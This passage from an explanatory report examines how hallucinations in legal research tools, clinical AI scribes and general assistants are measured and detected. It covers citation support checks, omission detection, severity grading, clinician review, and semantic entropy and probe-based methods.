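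LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, and that it had released an improved version in late April 2024. Magesh and colleagues had finished testing Lexis+ AI by then, so their results don't cover that version. LexisNexis also defended its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" by saying that users can open each linked reference.

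LexisNexis's promise covers only whether a cited source exists. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, written by a different judge. The search may have picked it because the plaintiff was called William Luther and the short order used the word "judge" nine times. The link worked, so the answer was consistent with the promise. Most legal vendors have since stopped claiming that their tools are hallucination-free, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*.

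### Newer tests

The Stanford rates are for products that the vendors have since changed or replaced. A more recent independent test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), compared three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law. An answer counted as accurate only if it was substantively correct and contained no incorrect elements. Accuracy made up half of the overall score.

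Alexi's answers were 80% accurate and the lawyers' were 71%, according to Alexi. This doesn't show that legal tools improved from 42% or 65% to 80% in a year, because the products, questions and grading were all different. LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that all four AI products had overall scores within four points of one another, which suggests that a dedicated tool may have little advantage in overall quality over a good general one. Alexi's remaining advantage was in sources. It was 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law (statutes and decisions rather than commentary).

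The results did not include the market leaders. At least one major vendor took part but then did not want its scores published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to be better than those of the products lawyers buy.

Newer models are not reliably better at citing cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 is no longer current, and its results don't predict how GPT-6.2 Astra will do, but they are a reason to test a new model before switching to it.

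Stronger models can also make subtler errors. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a test that Harvey, a legal AI company, ran on AI-written briefs. The best models cited real cases, but even they sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, concludes that evaluations appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each evaluation covers particular tools on particular tasks. A law firm therefore has to test the version it uses. It could start with 50 questions its lawyers have already researched, and grade both the answers and the citations.

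### How a support check works

Software first splits an answer into claims. The Westlaw answer about fraudulent loans contains two: that taking collateral counts as a return of part of the loan, and that the Supreme Court established this in *Robers*. The answer worded the second claim as "This was established in the Supreme Court case." The software has to replace "this" with the rule it refers to, or nobody could check the sentence on its own. It also has to keep qualifiers such as "usually" or "in Ohio," because removing them changes the legal claim.

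The software next has to find the relevant passage in the cited decision, which can run to dozens of pages. If the citation doesn't give the exact page, the software has to search the decision, and a search by similarity can easily find the wrong part. Judges often describe an argument at length before rejecting it, so the passage that most resembles a false claim may be the losing side's argument. The software should therefore also retrieve the surrounding paragraphs and the court's conclusion.

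An LLM judge then classifies the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and quotes the words that justify the classification. Ordinary code can confirm that those words appear in the court's decision. If the passage neither supports nor contradicts the claim, the software should search the rest of the court's decision before flagging the claim, since it may have retrieved the wrong passage.

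Finally, the software lists the unsupported claims, each with its quotation and page number, so that a lawyer can settle most of them quickly. The list should include claims that have no citation. Magesh and colleagues often saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the software added citations after writing the text and left out cases Westlaw had marked as no longer good law. If so, the claims most likely to be false would have no citation, and a check that looked only at citations would skip them.

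When a tool checks claims one by one, answers with more claims are more likely to get a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 5% per claim and mistakes are independent, 54% of answers with 15 claims, all sound, would have at least one flag. Keeping that share to 10% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.7% per claim. Blocking every flagged answer would make the tool nearly useless, so marking the doubtful sentences makes more sense. A lawyer should read the important cases anyway, and can use the flags to decide which to read first.

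Quotations need to be checked in the same way as other claims. In January 2026, lawyers in a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, admitted that they had revised a brief with AI without verifying its citations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that their corrected version removed the quotation marks around invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Software that only looked for quoted words in the cited decisions would have flagged the first version but might have passed the second.

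### What the law adds

A passage can support a claim word for word and still be the wrong authority for it. Magesh and colleagues did not automate their grading because deciding whether a source supports a legal claim requires judging how much weight the passage carries, and because the reason a claim is wrong may lie outside the cited document, for example in a later decision.

| Question | Evidence needed | Error in the study |
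|---|---|---|
| Did the court itself decide this? | The rest of the decision | Westlaw's tool presented a company's announcement as the court's ruling |
| Is it still the law? | Later decisions and statutes | Lexis+ AI relied on an overruled case and cited the decision that overruled it |
| Does it apply here? | The court's location and rank | Westlaw's tool claimed that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court |

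**Holdings and arguments.** A court's holding is the legal conclusion that decides the case. A decision also contains the facts, both sides' arguments and often a lower court's reasoning. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute about the online game *Second Life*, the judge wrote that the company had "announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection" for content they created. Westlaw's tool stated instead that the court had recognized that protection. The wording is almost identical, so a similarity test would pass it. An LLM judge might catch the error if it is prompted to check separately whether the statement came from the court, a party, a lower court or a dissenting judge.

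A legal research tool that confuses a lower court's ruling with the decision that reversed it can state the opposite of the law. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a trial court refused to enforce an agreement that barred a grocery store from a building. The appeals court reversed that ruling, but Westlaw's tool cited the case as evidence that such an agreement might be unenforceable.

**Overruled cases.** Lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. In Westlaw's citator, KeyCite, a red flag means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point. The claim may concern a different point that is still valid, so rejecting every flagged case would cause false alarms. The software has to identify which point the later court rejected.

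A citator can also miss that an answer relies on overruled law. In a trial run before the study, Lexis+ AI gave an outdated standard for judging abortion restrictions. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case with a positive citator symbol. But the answer relied on the case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. To catch this, the software has to look up both the cited case and the cases that the cited passage relies on.

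Commercial citators require paid subscriptions. Hicks reports that the nonprofit Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped label.

**Jurisdiction.** Code can easily catch some errors of this kind. A state court can't reverse the US Supreme Court on federal law, so a list of courts and their ranks is enough to reject the claim that a Nebraska court did so.

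Other errors appear only when the software compares several sources. Lexis+ AI stated that the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had not settled which standard of causation applies to certain claims of retaliation over medical leave. It cited one decision for one standard and two for another. The first was the most recent controlling decision and the other two were older rulings by lower courts, so the question was settled. Each citation might pass a check on its own, so the software has to check the conclusion against all three decisions, using their dates and courts.

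Jurisdiction is an even bigger problem in surveys of the law in all 50 states, which both Westlaw and LexisNexis now offer. Westlaw advertises that its version can "save hours or even days," as *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes. Small error rates add up across 50 states, as they do across DoorDash's 50 tests. Even with 98% accuracy per state, only about a third of surveys would be right about every state. Lawyers can limit their checking to the states they need, but for a national product launch they have to check all 50.

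*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluations should count a legal claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't justify it for the relevant place, date, court and stage of the case. The stage matters because a judge deciding whether a lawsuit may proceed usually assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. It would be a mistake to quote the decision as if the judge had found them to be true, even though the quoted words appear in it.

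This definition is stricter than groundedness and fits legal work better, but applying it requires more information about each source and more judgment from graders. A tool could implement part of it by storing the court, date, speaker and later treatment with each passage.

### General research agents

Deep research assistants have the same problem with a wider range of sources. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, cite DeepTRACE, an audit that found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, depending on the system, and many claims that the cited sources did not support.

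These figures can't be compared directly with the Stanford ones, because DeepTRACE's figure is per citation and the Stanford rate is per answer. If every answer had five citations, 17% of answers contained at least one bad citation, and the errors were independent, about 4% of citations would be bad. So the best result in DeepTRACE may be considerably worse than Lexis+ AI's, although the questions and grading also differed.

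Rasheed and colleagues attribute part of the problem to embedding search. A search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" finds papers that mention both the treatment and the symptom, whether they confirm the effect, refute it or study something else. They also describe a chemistry agent, ChemCrow, that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. Those answers were misgrounded in the same sense as the one citing *Miranda*.

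They propose that every key claim in a report should link to the specific evidence for it, and that the link should record whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim. Their standard has four measures:

- **Provenance coverage:** how many of the claims have such links.
- **Provenance soundness:** whether the linked evidence really supports the claims.
- **Contradiction transparency:** whether the report reveals conflicting evidence.
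- **Audit effort:** how much work a person needs to do to check the report.

A model can raise coverage without improving anything by attaching a link to every sentence. In Bloomberg's experiment with internal documents, requiring a citation after every sentence increased the number of invented links. A high coverage figure is therefore worth little unless someone also measures soundness.

Rasheed and colleagues want the software to check the links while it writes the report. That should help, because a model that detects a missing source early can search again or drop the claim before writing more text that depends on it. They also warn that a second model reviewing the draft often receives the same evidence as the first, so it may confirm that the report is consistent without detecting that the evidence is weak.

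For a legal memo, the saved link could include the case, the page, the supporting words and the date of the last citator check. If a court overruled the case a month later, the firm could find every memo that relied on it. Ordinary footnotes contain some of this information, but software can't easily use them to match each claim to the passage it depends on.

The proposal is a framework and offers no evidence that such links reduce errors. Its benefit also depends on people using the links, so audit effort is probably the most useful of the four measures. A lawyer is more likely to check one highlighted paragraph than a 40-page decision.

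### What the count of court filings can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of legal decisions about AI hallucinations. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by that date, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, although the database may not yet include some recent decisions. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

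Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Most of this material is invented citations, but the database also includes other false arguments. Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves and that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The count shows that hallucinations still regularly reach courts more than three years after a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. It can't show how often any tool makes mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings used each tool. It also leaves out errors that lawyers corrected before filing and errors that nobody noticed.

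The last omission could make dedicated legal tools look safer than they are. Suppose judges and opposing lawyers notice 90% of invented cases but only 10% of misgrounded citations. If lawyers switched from a tool that produced 100 invented cases to one that produced 50 misgrounded citations, bad citations would fall by half, but the number noticed would fall from 90 to 5. Such a shift could explain some of the decline in 2026, although the database alone isn't enough to tell.

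*Benchmarking Legal RAG* reports that most of the known incidents involved consumer chatbots. Dedicated legal tools have also contributed to errors in court. In April 2026, a court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?*. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

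A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described similar mistakes, complaining that Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI often cited cases for principles the cases did not establish. In one example, an answer about temporary insanity in Missouri sounded reasonable until the lawyer read the cited case. This is only one person's experience. Charlotin's count would not include the Missouri error, because the lawyer caught it by reading the case.

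Proposed professional rules differ on how much lawyers must verify. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring them to confirm that cited authorities exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would require anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Lawyers can confirm a citation with a free lookup, but they have to read the decision to vouch for its holding.

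## Clinical notes: finding invented and missing statements

An AI scribe records a medical consultation and drafts the note that the doctor would otherwise write. Software transcribes the recording, and a language model then writes up the medically relevant parts under standard headings, such as history, examination, diagnosis and plan. The doctor edits and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the patient's record.

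Errors can arise at each step. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes. One note listed cetirizine, an allergy tablet, instead of Cetraben, a skin cream with a similar name, so the software may have misheard the word. In another consultation, the doctor suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace. The transcript included the correction, but the note described the splint as applied.

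A scribe is easier to check than a legal research tool in one respect, because its source is a single conversation and software can compare the whole note with nearly all the evidence. The exceptions are inaudible words, things the doctor saw but didn't say aloud, and mistakes by an interpreter. In simulated visits, two scribes carried 55% and 60% of an interpreter's errors into the note, according to *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*. Checking the note against the interpreter's words would miss those errors.

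Mistakes in a note can also do harm long after the visit, because other doctors base their decisions on it. In one of Fox and colleagues' chest pain consultations, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. A hospital might then withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Missing a real allergy is just as dangerous. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that entered "nil known" for a patient who was allergic to prawns.

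### Hallucinations and omissions in 450 notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes from 25 primary care consultations, with actors as patients. They repeated this under 18 setups, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each sentence of a note against the transcript, and each sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

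| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of errors) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17% of errors) |

Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. There were about two major omissions for every three notes and about one major hallucination for every five notes. A check that looked only for invented statements would have missed most of the major errors.

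Changing the instructions made a large difference, not always for the better. Each figure below is a count across 25 notes.

| Change | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed style rules | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Fixed output fields, refined over several versions | 4 → 3 (including minor ones) | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |

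The style rules required a dose, frequency and reason for every medicine, any important negative findings, and a statement of whether the patient had drug allergies. The fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be chance, but the falls in omissions are more convincing. The team kept refining its prompts on a small set of consultations, so the gains would probably be smaller on new consultations.

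Asgari and colleagues, who work for the scribe vendor Tortus, conclude that their best versions made fewer errors than people do. They cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per note written by people. However, the results they highlight for their best versions cover only major errors. With minor omissions included, the version with detailed style rules left out 84 facts in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, not far below the human average of four. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these rates don't apply to current scribes.

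### Scribes on the market

Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through their three commercial scribes in summer 2026 and collected 565 notes. One language model listed possible errors. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each error it listed, and a third settled disagreements. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error.

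The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medications. Two of the products also described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The scribes had no access to patient records, and such access might have prevented some invented names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors, the rate was 24.8%.

The error rate depended heavily on what counted as an error. In a sample of 115 notes, the strict review found errors in 27.8%. When Fox and colleagues told one of the same models to count anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the figure rose to 96.5%. If a hospital compares two vendors' published error rates, the difference could therefore come from the instructions given to reviewers.

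Official reviews have found similar problems. Ontario's government tested 20 scribes before approving them for use by health care providers. Nine invented information and twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Seventeen missed important mental health details in at least one of two tests, and six missed them in both, so 23 of the 40 notes were missing such details. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) cautions that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025.

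In England, the patient watchdog Healthwatch found AI scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device.

The US Veterans Health Administration compared 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians on recordings of standardized visits. The clinicians' notes were consistently better, and the researchers recommended using scribes only for drafts, according to RT Magazine's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*. Cheng (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* that a randomized trial of two scribes in outpatient clinics found some improvement in measures of doctors' burnout, but that the notes still contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

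### Looking up each statement in the record

VeriFact, a system from Stanford (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), checks whether a patient's electronic health record supports each statement in a clinical text. A language model first splits the text into statements and the record into facts. For each statement, a search retrieves up to 50 relevant facts, along with details such as the date and the type of note. An LLM judge then labels the statement "supported," "not supported" or "not addressed." The "not supported" label covers contradictions and statements that are only partly supported.

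For each of 100 patients, the test used two summaries of the hospital stay, one written by a doctor and one by a language model. Together, the summaries contained 13,290 statements. Three clinicians labeled each statement, and additional doctors settled the cases where all three disagreed. The table shows results for the AI-written summaries.

| Unit checked | VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' final label | Clinicians' agreement with one another |
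|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Chung and colleagues' main comparison is 92.7% agreement for VeriFact against 88.5% for clinicians, but these figures come from different rows of the results table. On single claims, VeriFact did about as well as a clinician. It also had an easier target, because it was compared with a majority vote, which removes some individual mistakes, while clinicians were compared with one another. Fox and colleagues report that a later version reached 93.2%.

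Most statements in the AI-written summaries were supported, and clinicians readily agreed on those. When at least one clinician chose "not supported," agreement fell to between 31% and 34%. High overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of how well VeriFact catches errors.

VeriFact was also poor at separating "not supported" from "not addressed." Doctors need this distinction because a statement that contradicts the record needs correcting, while one that the record doesn't address may be new information from the visit. If a patient mentions a new tablet, only the transcript can confirm that they did. A scribe's note therefore needs checking against the transcript first, and then against the older record.

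VeriFact treats the record as true. If a doctor signs a note that wrongly lists diabetes, VeriFact can later use that note to support the same mistake. Chung and colleagues also acknowledge that VeriFact can't detect omissions.

### Looking up each fact in the note

To find omissions, software has to work in the other direction. It lists the important facts in the consultation and looks for each one in the note. Suppose a patient sees a doctor about a cough. The transcript contains nine important facts, and the scribe writes eight sentences:

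| Important fact in the transcript | Sentence in the note |
|---|---|
| The cough began five days ago | Cough for five days. |
| The patient coughs up green phlegm | Green phlegm. |
| The patient takes amlodipine for blood pressure | Takes amlodipine. |
| Penicillin once made the patient's throat swell | *missing* |
| Temperature is 38.2°C | Temperature 38.2°C. |
| The doctor hears crackles in the right lung | Crackles in right lung. |
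| The doctor diagnoses a chest infection | Chest infection. |
| The doctor prescribes doxycycline | Doxycycline prescribed. |
| The patient should return if breathless | Return if breathless. |

The transcript supports all eight sentences, so the note scores 100% on a check for hallucinations. But the note includes only eight of the nine facts, or 89%. The doctor heard about the penicillin and chose a different type of antibiotic, so today's treatment is safe. The danger is that another doctor will read the note at the next visit and prescribe amoxicillin, a form of penicillin.

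If the scribe had added a normal blood pressure reading that nobody took, only the check from note to transcript would have caught it. A wrong temperature would have failed both checks, because the transcript doesn't support the number in the note and the note doesn't contain the number in the transcript.

Simply asking an LLM judge whether anything is missing works badly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes that differed by one error. Depending on the design, judges gave the faulty note a lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Rewording the question or taking several votes didn't produce a usable check. Fox and colleagues attribute this to an omission leaving no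 text for the judge to examine.

Making the judge list the facts and look up each one helped, though the judge still missed most omissions. A single prompt that did both steps caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A version that checked each fact separately caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%, but cost up to ten times as much per note.

Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes from the commercial scribes they tested. At that rate, 154 of every 1,000 notes would have an omission. The single prompt would catch 57 of them and miss 97, with about 52 false alarms. These figures are rough because the thresholds that worked on the test notes did not carry over to real scribes' notes, so an operator would have to set them again for its own product.

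Neither method could reliably detect when a fact was missing from its proper section but mentioned elsewhere. For example, the plan might include "doxycycline because of penicillin allergy" while the allergy section is blank. A later doctor who looks only at the allergy section would miss the allergy.

Software could help with the most dangerous cases by blocking a doctor from signing a note until the allergy section contains an allergy, "none known" or "not discussed." The "not discussed" option is important because scribes often fill gaps with invented details. In one consultation where the patient's name was inaudible, a scribe recorded it as "Gemzar," the brand name of a cancer drug.

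Listing facts first helps a judge, even though it made Asgari and colleagues' notes much worse. One likely reason for the difference is that their model wrote the note from the list, so any mistake in the list could end up in the note. When a judge makes the same mistake, it misses an omission or raises a false alarm, but the note doesn't change.

### Grading errors by severity

The example note would also have scored 89% if it had left out the green phlegm instead of the allergy. A count gives both omissions the same weight, although only the missing allergy could kill the patient.

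Error counts can also mislead, because a scribe that makes fewer errors may be more dangerous. Suppose two scribes write 100 notes each. Scribe A makes 40 minor errors and one major error, while scribe B makes 10 minor errors and five major ones. B makes 15 errors to A's 41, but five times as many that could change a patient's treatment.

Averaging the severity of errors can hide the serious ones. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith et al., 2025) examined GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits and found hallucinations in 42% and omissions in 47%. The average error scored only 0.57 on a harm scale that went up to 7, but three errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. Adding a hundred trivial errors would have lowered the average without making those three any safer. The number of serious errors per 1,000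 notes is a better measure.

Graders need written definitions to rate severity consistently. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same facts without a rubric, the models' grades agreed little more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of facts. Asgari and colleagues use a second scale for major errors, which ranks possible harm by how serious and lasting it is and whether it affects one patient or several.

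Which errors need the strongest checks depends on how often they happen and how hard they are to notice, as well as how much harm they do. Engineers usually rank possible failures by these three factors in a method called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI-written clinical text. A missing allergy would rank high because the rest of the note looks normal, while any doctor would spot a patient named Gemzar (a cancer drug), so that error would rank low.

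### Whether the doctor's signature is a safeguard

A doctor is supposed to correct the draft before it enters the record, so the number of errors left after signing matters most to patients. None of the studies above measures this number directly.

The closest figure comes from an older technology, speech recognition. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in health care, cites a study of notes that doctors dictated using it. In that study, the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed them, so about 88% of the notes with such errors no longer contained one.

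*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports on a California pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. Omissions were the most common error, found in 18% of the rated drafts, followed by hallucinations, found in 11.5%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that posed a serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another told a patient to start taking aspirin that nobody had prescribed (Medical Economics, 2026).

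If physicians fixed 88% of the drafts with serious errors, about one signed note in 150 would still contain a serious error. That estimate is probably optimistic, because a dictation error often produces an odd word in text the doctor composed, while a scribe's mistakes are fluent and the doctor is reading the text for the first time.

Taylor and colleagues also found that physicians left 14.9% of notes unedited. The physicians may still have checked all of these notes, although Medical Economics treats the figure as a warning sign. At least 60% of the rated drafts had none of the errors the physicians were looking for, so many of the unedited notes may have been correct. Editing doesn't prove that a note is safe either, since a physician can fix the wording and overlook a missing allergy.

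What doctors change is more informative. In 200 visits, they most often edited orders (40%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%), while only 7.2% of edits concerned style, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that doctors edit the diagnosis and plan most heavily. Asgari and colleagues found more major hallucinations in the plan than in any other section, so doctors seem to be focusing on the right section. The history, where allergies are usually recorded, may get less attention.

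In a survey described in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, health professionals reported verifying 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. As AI scribes make fewer errors, health professionals may therefore become less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Thorough checking also takes more time than doctors have. VeriFact's clinicians spent 1,618 hours on about 40,000 labels, or 2.4 minutes each. At that pace, checking the 29 sentences in an average note from Asgari and colleagues' study would take 70 minutes. A doctor who has just seen the patient can check a note much faster from memory, but memory is less reliable after a full day of appointments.

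The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) recommends that scribe software make users confirm that they have reviewed each note. The province's purchasing agency agreed to study whether this is feasible. A confirmation box makes responsibility clear, but a doctor can tick it without reading the note. A more useful design would show the doctor each unsupported sentence beside the relevant part of the transcript, list important facts that seem to be missing, and ask for separate confirmation of allergies and medications.

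A clinic can measure how well its doctors catch errors in drafts by comparing a random sample of recordings with both the draft and the signed note. Suppose reviewers find a serious error in 26 of 500 drafts, and eight of those errors remain in the signed notes. The doctors caught 18 of 26, or 69%, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 50% to 83%. The clinic has to keep the recordings and unedited drafts long enough to make this comparison. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* points out that there are no established standards for keeping such records.

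## Semantic entropy: checking answers that have no source

A doctor can check an AI scribe's note against the recording of the visit. Someone who asks a general assistant when a local bridge opened has no source to check the answer against, because the model answers from what it learned in training. A RAG tool has the same problem when its search finds nothing and the model answers anyway, and Datadog's detector skips those answers.

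The remaining evidence comes from the model itself, such as whether it gives the same answer when the question is repeated. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this idea into a measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), and many later studies use it for comparison. It targets what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets might correctly answer "KRAS G12C" or wrongly answer "KRAS G12D," depending only on the randomness in how it chooses words.

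### Asking the same question ten times

The software asks the model a question about ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. Farquhar and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5, make these comparisons. The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out they are:

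H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose the ten answers about the bridge give three different years:

| Answer | Times given | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1934 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1928 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.03 |

If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If all ten differ, it is about 2.30.

The score is the same for every answer to a question, so it can flag a correct one. If the bridge did open in 1931, half the answers are right, but the entropy is still 1.03 and a user who got "1931" would see a false alarm. The method can also miss wrong answers, which is more serious. If the model answers "1934" all ten times, the entropy is 0 even though every answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses errors a model makes consistently, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

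The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998." The software put these in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

The standard version of semantic entropy weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. A simpler version counts answers, as in the table, and performed about as well, so an operator can use the method with a closed model that returns only text.

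### How well it predicted mistakes

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and elementary math. They withheld any accompanying passages, so the models had to answer from memory. The table shows the average AUROC, the chance that a method rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one.

| Method | AUROC |
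|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 79% |
| Showing the model several of its answers and asking whether the main one is true | 70% |
| Entropy of the exact wording, ignoring meaning | 69% |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 69% |

The trained classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which is an advantage for a general assistant that users can ask about anything.

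Longer answers take more work to check because they contain many claims. In a second test, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, and software extracted 150 claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the software measured how well those answers agreed with one another and with the claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

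However, this method quickly becomes expensive. With two questions per claim, a 20-claim answer would need 120 extra answers. Even a short reply costs roughly ten times as much as usual because it needs ten answers, although the software can request them at the same time to limit the delay.

### Getting the signal from one answer

Asking the model the same question fewer times saves money. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method that needed 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance, or about six instead of ten.

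Other methods need only one answer. At each step, a model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and an even spread suggests uncertainty. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combines the average and the highest uncertainty in an answer into one score. Across eight sets of questions and ten models, the score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from methods that ask the same question repeatedly. The operator needs the word probabilities, which some providers do not supply.

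A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the answering model's activations (its internal numbers). *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes training one to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. The training needs no labels for right and wrong answers, and the probes worked better on new tasks than probes trained on correctness. The semantic entropy probes were less accurate than methods that use ten times as much computation.

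In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. To get training examples, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each of these details in thousands of long answers and label it as supported or not. Each probe learned to score every word or piece of a word. A detail's score is the highest score within it, because often only part of it is wrong, such as the last digits of a birth year.

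They also tried a stronger version that slightly changes the model by adding small trained components called LoRA adapters. The table shows the share of hallucinated details or answers that each method caught in Llama 3.3 70B's output, at a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 39% | 26% | 55% |
| Simple probe | 65% | 65% | 86% |
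| Probe with LoRA | 72% | 71% | 95% |

Probes did much better than semantic entropy, especially on long answers. But a 10% false alarm rate per detail is high. If an answer contains 20 correct names and dates and false alarms are independent, the probe has an 88% chance of flagging at least one. Some of the flags counted as false alarms may have caught real errors, because the labels were imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the labeling method caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

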